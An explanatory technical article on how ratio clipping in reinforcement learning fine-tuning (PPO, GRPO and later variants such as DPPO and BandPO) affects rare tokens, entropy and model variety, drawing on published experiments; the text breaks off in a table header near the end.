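# Ratio clipping in reinforcement learning fine-tuning and its effect on rare behaviours

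## How does reinforcement learning fine-tuning work, and what is ratio clipping for?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. The model answers many prompts, a scoring procedure grades the answers, and the training software adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two main uses. In preference training, a second model trained on human judgements supplies the scores. In training on verifiable tasks, such as mathematics or programming, a program can check the answers directly.

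The dominant algorithms for reinforcement learning fine-tuning include a safeguard called ratio clipping. It limits how far each update can move the probability of a token, the word or word fragment that a model writes at each step. The usual version limits the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. This limit takes effect most often on rare tokens, those with a low probability in their context. This raises the question of how clipping affects rare behaviours, which are kinds of whole response that a model seldom gives, such as an unusual approach to a proof or an unsafe answer that appears once in many thousand tries.

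### One training step

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model, viewed as this distribution, is called the policy. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). At each step, a frozen copy of the current policy generates a group of responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. The paper's experiments used 64 rollouts per prompt. A reward model or a checking program scores every rollout. The algorithm then calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the rollout's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

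If a mathematics problem has eight rollouts, two right (score 1) and six wrong (score 0), the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When only the final answer is scored, every token in a response gets the same advantage, including filler words and any false starts on the way to a right answer. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no signal.

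The training software then takes a gradient step. For each token in each rollout, it computes the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that token more likely. It multiplies this direction by the advantage, averages the results over all the tokens, and moves the weights a short way in the resulting direction. Each token's contribution to the update raises that token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Because all tokens share the same weights, this contribution also changes the probabilities of other tokens, including some in quite different responses.

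Researchers measure the effect of such training on a model's variety in two ways. One is entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) gives the standard formula, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy towards zero during training. The policy then writes nearly the same response every time, which leaves few differences within a group to learn from.

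The other kind of measurement counts solved problems. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k samples, and pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, its expected mean@64 on that problem is 5%, but its chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is about 96%. Pass@k with a large k therefore detects abilities that the model shows only rarely. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, for one model with 7 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over K samples but left pass@K unchanged. It concludes that training made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, and did not give it new abilities.

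### Why old rollouts become unreliable

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, because a reasoning model may produce tens of thousands of tokens per answer. Lambert describes this generation as a strong bottleneck in training. Developers therefore like to take several gradient steps on each batch of rollouts, commonly one to four, before they sample again. After the first step, however, the policy being trained is no longer the one that generated the rollouts.

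Importance sampling, a standard statistical correction, deals with part of the problem. For each token it uses the probability ratio

r = (probability of the token under the current policy) / (probability under the policy that sampled it).

If the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current policy gives it 0.15, then r = 1.5. The current policy would choose this token 1.5 times as often at this point in the text, so its contribution is multiplied by 1.5.

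This token-by-token correction is incomplete, because a change early in a response alters which continuations the model writes next, and the old rollouts contain the old mix of continuations. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) states that an estimate of performance computed from old samples matches true performance to first order, meaning that its value and slope are both correct at the old policy. A small enough step that improves the estimate will therefore also improve true performance, but the estimate gives no guidance on how small the step must be.

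Schulman, Levine and colleagues proved that a policy's true performance after an update is at least the performance estimated from the old policy's samples, minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any context. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old policy for the estimate to be reliable.

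Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived versions of the bound for language models. In their exact expression for the error, the change at each token multiplies the combined change at all later tokens, so the error is tiny when every ratio is near 1 and grows quickly as the ratios move away from 1. One of their bounds has a penalty of 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest possible reward, T is the length of the response and D is the largest total variation distance at any token. For a response of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a D of only 0.001 gives a penalty of about 2, while the largest possible improvement is 1. A second bound depends on the total distance over a response and is tighter when the policy changes at only a few tokens. The theory therefore explains why updates should stay small, but at realistic lengths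 it does not guarantee improvement for the step sizes that people use.

Each update in TRPO, the algorithm in the 2015 paper, maximises the estimate while capping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. (KL divergence is another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The cap departs from the theory, which prescribes a penalty that would have made the steps very small. TRPO worked on simulated robots and Atari games, but it is hard to scale to large models because it needs second-order information about how the policy responds to its weights.

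### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a few lines of code. Their algorithm, PPO, maximises the average over all sampled tokens (or, in their robot tasks, actions) of

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ),

where A is the advantage. The clip function returns r itself if r lies between the lower limit 1 − ε and the upper limit 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. This is symmetric clipping, with the same ε on both sides. The usual value is 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.

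The formula's effect depends on the sign of the advantage and the value of the ratio. The table uses ε = 0.2 and advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Position of the ratio | Example r | rA | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | below the lower limit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | push up, back towards 1 |
| +1 | between the limits | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | push up |
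| +1 | above the upper limit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | below the lower limit | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | between the limits | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | push down |
| −1 | above the upper limit | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | push down, back towards 1 |

In the two rows marked "none", the minimum is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token adds nothing to the update. For example, at r = 1.5 with a positive advantage, the objective equals 1.2, and it would still equal 1.2 at r = 1.6. In both rows, the token's probability has already moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours. In every other case, the token keeps its gradient. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same rule as a single test, in which a token keeps its gradient if A(r − 1) ≤ 0 or |r − 1| ≤ ε.

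In the row with A = +1 and r = 0.7, a token from a good response has become less likely. This can happen because updates for other tokens change the same weights. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient that pushes the token's probability back up. With the clip function alone, the objective would be constant at 0.8, so this gradient would be zero. Wang, He and colleagues tried that simplification in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) and found that it performed extremely badly.

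The updates that clipping doesn't remove vary in strength, because the gradient of rA is r times the ordinary update, which is A times the gradient of the token's log-probability. A token with a positive advantage and r = 0.5 therefore gets half the ordinary update. If the advantage is negative and r = 5, the update lowers the token's probability with five times the ordinary strength, and the formula doesn't limit how large that factor can get. Later variants give the two clipping limits different values, compute one ratio for a whole response, or cap the factor without removing the gradient.

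In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues tested whether any limit is necessary by running each version of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very negative score on one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, against 0.76 for ε = 0.1 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. These results are good evidence that repeated steps on the same data need some restraint. However, the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the best ε in this test is a poor guide to the right ε for a language model.

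GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective unchanged but computes advantages differently. PPO usually trains a second network to predict future reward at each point and measures advantages against that prediction. GRPO instead compares each rollout with its group, which saves the memory a second network would need. The original GRPO objective also has a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training. The penalty limits drift over many steps, whereas clipping acts within the few steps between one round of sampling and the next. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty, which leaves clipping as a larger part of the remaining restraint on the policy.

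### When the clip has something to do

On the first gradient step after sampling, the current policy and the sampling policy are the same, so r = 1 for every token. Every ratio is then within the clipping limits, and the clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped one. Clipping can affect the gradient only from the second step on, once the policy has changed.

In the original GRPO experiments, the DeepSeek researchers made only one update after each round of sampling. As long as the same software computed both probabilities in the ratio, clipping never took effect, so it cannot explain why pass@K failed to rise in their run.

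In practice, large training systems use one program, the inference engine, to write rollouts quickly, and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. Even with the same weights and text, the two programs assign somewhat different probabilities to the same token, a problem called the training-inference mismatch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to differences in low-level routines, the order in which numbers are added, and numerical precision. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network.

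The sampling and training software give most tokens nearly the same probability. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference per batch but a maximum that can reach 1.0, which means that one gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes a less extreme case, in which a token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software and as little as 0.01 in the training software, while the probabilities of neighbouring tokens differed by about 0.001.

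The effect of such a token on clipping depends on which ratio the system clips, so two systems with the same ε can clip different tokens. Yu and colleagues distinguish an update ratio from a mismatch ratio. The update ratio compares the training engine's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling, so it starts at 1 and measures only how far training has moved the policy. The mismatch ratio compares the two engines on the same weights. Some systems clip the update ratio and apply the mismatch ratio as a separate weight, often with a cap. Others divide the training engine's current probability directly by the inference engine's recorded one, and then, as Lambert points out, the clipped ratio differs from 1 before any learning has taken place. In such a system, the LongCat token would start at about r = 0.025, far below the lower limit of 0.8. With a negative advantage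 it would get no downward push, and with a positive one its upward push would have a fortieth of the normal strength.

A more basic remedy is to reduce the mismatch itself. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes doing this with a more precise number format. It argues that reweighting can correct the biased gradient but still leaves a model tuned for one engine and deployed on another.

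### A stopped push is not a bound

A ratio can move outside the limits of 0.8 and 1.2 despite clipping. Clipping removes a token's own contribution to the update only once the ratio has passed a limit, and a single large step can carry the ratio well past it before the clip has any effect. The ratio can then move even further out. Wang and colleagues proved that if the update from all the other samples points in a direction that moves the ratio further out, a small enough step will do so, even though the token itself contributes nothing. Similar samples produce similar gradients, which makes this likely. Momentum, which common optimisers use to carry part of earlier updates into later ones, can have the same effect.

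Wang's group also measured how often this happens. Over a million samples from standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, the condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. The upper limit on the ratio was 1.2, but the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks. The experiments did not include language models, but the argument about shared weights applies equally to them.

Even if clipping did keep ratios within its limits, the policy could still leave the trust region. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rollout contains the first, an update that changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leaves the sampled token's ratio at exactly 1. But the update eliminates the third token, which makes the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one infinite. A trust region based on total variation is less strict, and *You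 May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) argues that keeping ratios between 0.5 and 2 would enforce one. The ratios above 4 in Wang's experiments fall outside even this wider range.

Clipping is therefore related to the trust region statistically. Qi and colleagues point out that the total variation distance between the two policies at a given point in the text equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. The clip tests |r − 1| only for the sampled token, so it uses a single draw to assess how far apart the two distributions are.

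## Why does a limit on the probability ratio bind hardest on rare tokens?

A limit on the probability ratio limits relative change, so the absolute change it allows is proportional to the token's starting probability. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a token rises from 0.01 to 0.012, or from 0.5 to 0.6. A token that starts above about 0.83 never reaches the upper limit, because 1.2 times its starting probability is more than 1.

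No single value of ε suits both rare and common tokens. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08. Under the usual limit of ε = 0.2, its probability can rise by only 0.016, although there is room for it to rise by 0.92. Allowing a rise of 0.4 in one round would require an ε of about 5. For a token with probability 0.8, that ε would allow a rise of 4.0, although the probability can rise by at most 0.2.

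The lower limit is also proportional, but it does apply to probable tokens, where it permits large drops in probability. Qi and colleagues compare a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first has a ratio of 100, far beyond any usual limit, yet its probability rises by less than 0.01. The second has a ratio of 0.808, just inside the lower limit of 0.8, but its probability falls by 0.19, about nineteen times as much.

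Clipping slows a rare token's rise but does not prevent it, because each new round of sampling resets the ratio to 1. If the limit held exactly, a token whose probability grew by 20% per round would need 22 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and 47 rounds to reach 0.5 from 0.0001. It would also have to appear in a high-scoring rollout in every round, and a token with a probability of 0.0001 may not be sampled at all in many rounds.

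This observation predates its use for language models. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) pointed out that a constant clipping range is relatively strict on actions the old policy does not prefer, and that this hampers exploration. It proposed wider ranges for such actions, within the trust region.

### Rare tokens also move fastest

Narrow limits matter for rare tokens because their ratios change faster than those of common tokens. This difference comes from how a language model produces probabilities. The model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each token's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary.

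Suppose the sampled token has probability p. Its log-probability has a derivative of 1 − p with respect to its own logit and −q with respect to the logit of another token with probability q, as Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, show in their appendix. A gradient step of size η with advantage A therefore changes the sampled token's logit by ηA(1 − p) and every other logit by −ηAq. Multiplying each change by its derivative and adding up gives, for a small step,

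change in log p ≈ ηA[ (1 − p)² + Σ q² ],

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, the sum is close to zero. If it all sits on one rival, the sum equals (1 − p)². The bracket thus lies between (1 − p)² and 2(1 − p)², which is about 1 to 2 for a token at 0.01 and only 0.01 to 0.02 for a token at 0.9. With the remainder spread in the same way in both cases, the rare token's log-ratio moves 98 times as fast.

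The table follows one upward push with ηA = 0.1, computed exactly for the case of a single rival.

| Old probability | Probability at the upper limit | New probability | Ratio | Probability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0122 | 1.216 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.117 | 1.174 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 1.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | out of reach | 0.902 | 1.002 | 0.002 |

The tokens at 0.01 and 0.9 gain almost the same amount of probability, but only the rare token has crossed its limit. The token at 0.5 gains more than ten times as much and is still well within its limit. The same holds when the update lowers probabilities, because reversing the sign of A only reverses the direction of the change.

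The derivation assumes that each logit can change independently. Real training changes weights that all tokens share, usually with an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, so the factor of 98 may not hold in an actual run. The general pattern still seems to hold. Yang and colleagues measured the gradient over all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that its size was roughly proportional to 1 − p.

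Numerical noise also creates a mismatch between the training and inference engines, mainly in the ratios of rare tokens. A small error in one token's logit shifts that token's log-probability by about (1 − p) times the error, where p is the token's probability, so the shift is larger for rare tokens. Qi and colleagues plotted the mismatch for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with identical weights in both engines. The ratios were highly volatile at low probabilities, while the differences in probability stayed stable. In a system that clips the ratio between the two engines, rare tokens are therefore the most likely to start near or past a limit.

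### One sampled token as a measure of the whole distribution

A large ratio on a rare token adds little to the total variation distance between the old and new policies. That distance is half the average of |r − 1|, with each token weighted by its old probability. The clip checks the ratio of one sampled token without this weighting, so a rare token can exceed the limit even when the policy as a whole has moved little.

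In a context with two possible tokens, an update that moves their probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.98 and 0.02 changes the policy by a total variation distance of 0.01. Half of |r − 1| for a sampled token is an estimate of that distance. If the rollout contains the rare token, r = 2 and the estimate is 0.5, fifty times the true distance. If it contains the common token, r is about 0.99 and the estimate is about 0.005, half the true distance. The estimates average out to 0.01 over many draws, but the clip acts on each draw separately, so for the same policy change it would clip the update on the rare token but not on the common one.

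This makes the ratio test a noisy estimate whose errors depend on the token's probability. A large change in a rare token's ratio usually occurs when the overall distribution has barely moved, while a small change in a common token's ratio can accompany a considerable shift. However, this argument applies to one context at a time. A response contains thousands of tokens, so without any limit on the rare ones, changes could still add up to a large change over the whole response.

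### Which tokens lose their gradient

Measurements from training runs agree with the arithmetic. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems with limits of 0.8 and 1.28 on the probability ratio. The clipped tokens typically had sampling probabilities below 0.15 and tended to occur where entropy was high.

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found the same combination while training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA to give shorter answers. About 1% of tokens were clipped. These had a much lower average probability than the rest, and those clipped at the upper limit had the higher entropy. Prominent examples included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which reasoning models often use when turning to a different approach, and connectives such as "thus" and "also".

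Li and colleagues measured the share of clipping events in which a token with probability below 0.2 hit the upper limit. In a 3-billion-parameter model the share was about 20%, and with symmetric clipping it reached 60% during the first 50 steps, when entropy was falling fastest. These figures exclude rare tokens that hit the lower limit, so they understate how much of all clipping affects rare tokens. Still, a steady share of 20% means that preventing rare tokens from becoming more likely is only one of several effects of clipping.

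Which words are clipped is weaker evidence than how probable they were. Qi and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that their system clipped most often at step 50 of another run, separately for well-scored and badly scored responses. "Wait" and "Since" appear on both lists, and "However" and "Thus" appear on the list for badly scored responses. They conclude that clipped tokens are often critical for the task. But the lists also contain "the", "in", "to", "this", commas, brackets, line breaks and many digits. Ranking by count favours common tokens, so "the" could make the list even if the system clipped a tiny fraction of its occurrences. To show that clipping singles out reasoning words, one would need to compare the fraction of their occurrences that are clipped with the fraction for other words of similar probability. A common word can also be a rare token in the sense used here, if the model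 gave most of the probability to a different word at that point.

The same group tested this more directly by keeping the limits of 0.8 and 1.28 for most tokens and removing them for every token whose sampling probability was below a threshold α. With α = 0.1, the training reward rose substantially faster than with the limits on all tokens. Removing both limits worked better than removing either one alone. This is causal evidence that clipping rare tokens slows learning, at least for one small model on mathematics. The experiment does not show which of these rare tokens helped, and training reward does not measure how varied the solutions were.

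The paper also reports that the average probability of the remaining clipped tokens rose as α increased, and takes this as confirmation of the bias. The average would have risen anyway, because tokens with probability below α could no longer be clipped.

### Limits on probability instead of ratio

If the ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, a natural remedy is to measure that movement directly. Qi and colleagues propose DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), which is one-sided like PPO's rule. A token loses its gradient only if its advantage is pushing the ratio further from 1 and the distance between the old and new distributions exceeds a threshold δ.

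Storing full distributions over a vocabulary of some 100,000 tokens takes too much memory, so DPPO's simplest version tracks only two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. The total variation distance is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Merging the other tokens can hide changes among them but cannot add any, so this approximation never exceeds the true distance.

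With δ = 0.15, a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.16 before the limit removes its gradient, compared with 0.012 under symmetric clipping. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 exceeds this limit, but Qi and colleagues set δ to 0.2 in most of their larger runs, which allows the fall of 0.19. Their other version, which applies a threshold of 0.05 to the KL divergence between the two-outcome distributions, would not allow it, because the divergence is about 0.18, compared with less than 0.01 for the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01.

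Ratio clipping holds back both the growth and the suppression of rare tokens, and a limit on the change in probability removes both restraints. Under symmetric clipping, a token that starts at 0.01 with a negative advantage is no longer pushed down once its probability reaches 0.008. Under DPPO with δ = 0.15, a token that starts below 0.15 can drop almost to zero in one round without reaching the limit, because it has less than δ to lose.

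The binary version also misses changes among the tokens that were not sampled. In the earlier three-token example, the sampled token stays at 0.5 while another disappears, so the measured change is zero although the true distance is 0.2. A second approximation tracks the 20 most probable tokens separately and would detect this change. In one run, these 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The two approximations performed about equally well, and DPPO was more stable and scored higher than ratio clipping in the larger runs.

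BandPO, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps a clip on the ratio but computes its limits afresh for each token. The limits are the highest and lowest probability that any distribution within a distance δ of the old one gives the sampled token, divided by its old probability. The extreme cases turn out to be those in which all other tokens keep their relative proportions. This reduces a problem with 100,000 unknowns to one equation in r, which the software solves numerically or, for some distances, with a formula:

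- for total variation, the limits are 1 ± δ/p, which is the same rule as DPPO's binary version;
- for the Pearson χ² divergence, the average of (r − 1)², they are 1 ± √(δ(1 − p)/p).

If a formula gives a probability below 0 or above 1, BandPO uses 0 or 1 instead. Its experiments mainly used the KL divergence with δ = 0.05. In that case, solving the equation gives a maximum of about 0.078 for a token at 0.01, and a range of about 0.78 to 0.97 for a token at 0.9. Symmetric clipping would let the token at 0.9 fall to 0.72. BandPO is therefore looser than ratio clipping for rare tokens and tighter for common ones.

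In the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens overall as symmetric clipping did, but almost none of them were rare tokens whose probability was rising. Entropy settled near 0.2 instead of 0.02. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 22.0%, compared with 17.6% for symmetric clipping and 20.5% with the upper limit raised to 1.28. When Li and colleagues loosened BandPO's limits for common tokens to match that raised limit, accuracy fell to 20.5%. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from tighter limits on common tokens, not just looser limits on rare ones. Like DPPO's binary version, BandPO checks only the sampled token, so it can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens.

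Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, address that gap by adding a second test to ordinary ratio clipping. They compute the entropy of the whole next-token distribution before and after the update. If the ratio of new to old entropy is outside 0.95 to 1.05, the token contributes no gradient. In their example, the probabilities of four tokens change from 0.85, 0, 0.15 and 0 to 0.82, 0.064, 0.07 and 0.046. The first token's probability ratio is 0.96, so ratio clipping does nothing, but entropy has risen from 0.42 to 0.67, a ratio of about 1.6.

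The extra test removed about 20% of tokens, while ratio clipping in the same setting removed 0.02%. Accuracy still improved on most benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 62.0% to 62.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 45.9% to 48.4% on the 2025 AIME. Most of the removed tokens came from low-entropy contexts and were often pieces of mathematical notation such as "frac" and "sqrt". Words like "wait" and "therefore" mostly kept their gradients.

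Whether this rule favours rare tokens depends on how certain the model is about the next token. When it is nearly certain, entropy is close to zero, so a tiny absolute change in entropy is a large relative one. With two possible tokens at 0.99 and 0.01, entropy has grown by 5% once the rare token reaches about 0.0106, whereas the ratio limit allows 0.012. The rule is then stricter on the rare token than symmetric clipping. It also discards the gradient whatever the sign of the token's advantage, so it can block an update that would have moved the policy back towards the old one. When many continuations are plausible, entropy is high, and a rare token's probability can grow a good deal before entropy changes enough to trigger the rule.

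### Do rare tokens already have too much influence?

The derivation that explains why rare tokens reach their limits so quickly also supports the complaint that they influence training too much. Yang and colleagues argue that if a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, rare tokens dominate each update and disturb the common ones. A token with probability 0.01 produces about ten times the gradient of a token with probability 0.9.

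To test this, they took batches from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about who is lying, and applied the update for selected tokens only. Updating only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 closely reproduced the pattern of changes from the full update. It also moved the tokens above 0.75 more than updating only those tokens did. In the full update, tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage should have become more probable, but slightly fewer than half did.

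The measurements used plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001, whereas the training runs used an adaptive optimiser and a step size of 0.000001. The interference may therefore be larger or smaller in real training, but the two remedies that Yang and colleagues derived from it helped there.

Advantage reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability. With α = 0.3, a token with probability 0.01 keeps about 70% of its advantage and a token with probability 0.9 keeps 97%. The other method, Lopti, updates tokens with probabilities at or below 0.5 first and the rest afterwards, so that the second update can repair damage from the first. On the logic puzzles, advantage reweighting raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 36% in relative terms, Lopti by 39%, and the two together by 46%. Reversing the order in Lopti made training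 collapse, which suggests that its benefit comes from the repair. On mathematics the gains were about one percentage point, and the best α differed between the tasks.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) later retested advantage reweighting against GRPO with a raised upper limit. Reweighting raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 28.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 40.6% to 41.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, nearly all of the gain came from two tests of scientific and general knowledge, and average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks hardly changed.

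This retest and the experiment that removed the limits below α both trained the same small model on mathematics problems from the DAPO collection. Giving rare tokens more gradient raised the training reward faster, and giving them less slightly improved the benchmark scores. These findings are compatible because clipping and reweighting act at different times. Reweighting weakens every update to a rare token from the first gradient step, while clipping leaves the early updates at full strength and removes later ones once the ratio has passed its limit. A rare token's early updates can therefore disturb neighbouring tokens, and clipping can later remove useful signal. Yang and colleagues also kept clipping in place, with limits of 0.8 and 1.24, so their results do not show that clipping was already correcting the imbalance.

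Weaker updates on rare tokens also did not visibly reduce the model's less frequent successes. In the two mathematics runs, advantage reweighting raised pass@16 on the 2024 AIME from 28.9% to 35.6% and from 32.2% to 33.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to two problems at most. They are too small to establish a benefit, but they cast doubt on a simple rule that larger gradients for rare tokens produce more variety.

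Another reason for caution about freeing every rare token from the limit is that some are mistakes, and GRPO rewards every token in a response when the final answer is right. Lou and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, mark local errors in high-scoring responses during the first 50 updates of a run. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each point they checked. These counts include tokens of any probability, so they show that GRPO rewards errors but not that the errors are rare tokens.

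The method in Lou and colleagues compares a token's log-probability with the expected log-probability under the model's distribution in that context. A token at 0.01 is suspicious if the model gave 0.99 to another token. If it was one of a hundred equally likely options, its log-probability equals the expected value, and the method does not change its credit. Both the ratio limit and advantage reweighting would treat these two tokens alike, since neither considers how the rest of the probability is distributed. Suspicious tokens in well-scored responses keep part of their positive advantage, so useful but unlikely tokens can still accumulate reward over many rollouts. This raised the averages for the two models to 31.8% and 43.8%, more than advantage reweighting achieved.

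## Does clipping make a model more predictable even when the reward carries no information?

The upper limit restrains the growth of rare tokens, which keeps probability on the tokens that already have most of it, while the lower limit restrains the suppression of rare tokens, which keeps some of the probability spread out. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked out that, in the conditions typical of language models, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Both effects can occur even when the reward carries no information about the response.

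### How each limit changes entropy

A token's surprisal is s = −log π, where π is its current probability, so rare tokens have high surprisal. The entropy H is the average surprisal of the next token. Making a token more likely spreads the distribution out and raises entropy if the token's surprisal is above H, and lowers entropy if it is below H.

For one update in one context, Park and colleagues split the change in entropy into three parts:

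change in H ≈ c { E[A(s − H)] + L·E[A⁻(s − H) | below] − U·E[A⁺(s − H) | above] }.

Here E is an average over tokens drawn from the current policy, and c is the step size times how often the context occurs. L is the chance that a drawn token's ratio is below the lower limit, and U is the chance that it is above the upper limit. A⁺ is the advantage when it is positive and zero otherwise, and A⁻ is the size of the advantage when it is negative and zero otherwise.

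The first part is the update without clipping, and the other two correct for the pushes that clipping removes. The lower limit cancels pushes down, which has the same effect as adding equal pushes up, so its part has a plus sign. The upper limit cancels pushes up, so its part has a minus sign.

The formula applies to the natural policy gradient, an idealised update that multiplies each token's probability by an exponential of its push and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For ordinary gradient ascent, Park and colleagues derived a formula of the same form that also weights each token's contribution by its probability. Both formulas leave out effects proportional to the square of the step size.

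Suppose a coin toss decides whether each response scores 1 or 0. The advantage is then unrelated to the tokens in the response and averages zero, so the first part vanishes. To this order, any systematic change in entropy therefore comes from the two clipping corrections. A⁺ and A⁻ also have the same average size, so each correction is a shared constant times the chance of drawing a token beyond its clipping limit, times the average amount by which the surprisal of such tokens exceeds H.

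With real rewards, the first part usually lowers entropy by itself. In Park's runs with no upper limit on the ratio and a lower limit of 0.8, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones.

### Why one dominant token matters

The two corrections have the stated signs only if the tokens beyond the limits are more surprising than average, meaning their probabilities are below e^(−H). Park and colleagues proved that this holds when one token has nearly all the probability. That token's probability cannot rise enough to reach the upper limit, and a small update cannot reduce it enough to cross the lower limit. Only the other tokens can cross a limit, and all of them are more surprising than average.

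A small example shows both corrections. Four tokens start with probabilities 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. After some updates, one rare token has risen to 0.025 and another has fallen to 0.015, so the entropy is now 0.292.

| Token | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Surprisal minus H | Effect of clipping on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dominant | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | −0.23 | none |
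| risen | 0.02 | 0.025 | 1.25 | 3.40 | −0.085 |
| unchanged | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 3.62 | none |
| fallen | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.75 | 3.91 | +0.059 |

The last column is the current probability times the excess surprisal, without the shared constant. Its total is −0.026, so the next update lowers entropy on average, even though the coin tosses favour no token.

In a near-uniform policy, every token's surprisal is almost equal to H, so both corrections are close to zero whichever tokens cross the limits. Park and colleagues checked this by training a randomly initialised model with 1.5 billion parameters on random rewards. Clipping almost never took effect with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so they tightened the limits to 0.98 and 1.02. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by less than 0.0001, whether they kept both limits or removed either one. The drift in pretrained models therefore depends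 on the shape of their distributions as well as on the clipping rule.

The table gives the share of contexts in which the most probable token had a probability of at least 90% or 99%, for two models of about 70 billion parameters. Park and colleagues took these measurements before reinforcement learning, and they report that token probabilities typically become more concentrated during it.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B, at least 90% | Qwen2.5-72B, at least 99% | Llama3-70B, at least 90% | Llama3-70B, at least 99% |
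|---|---|---|---|---|
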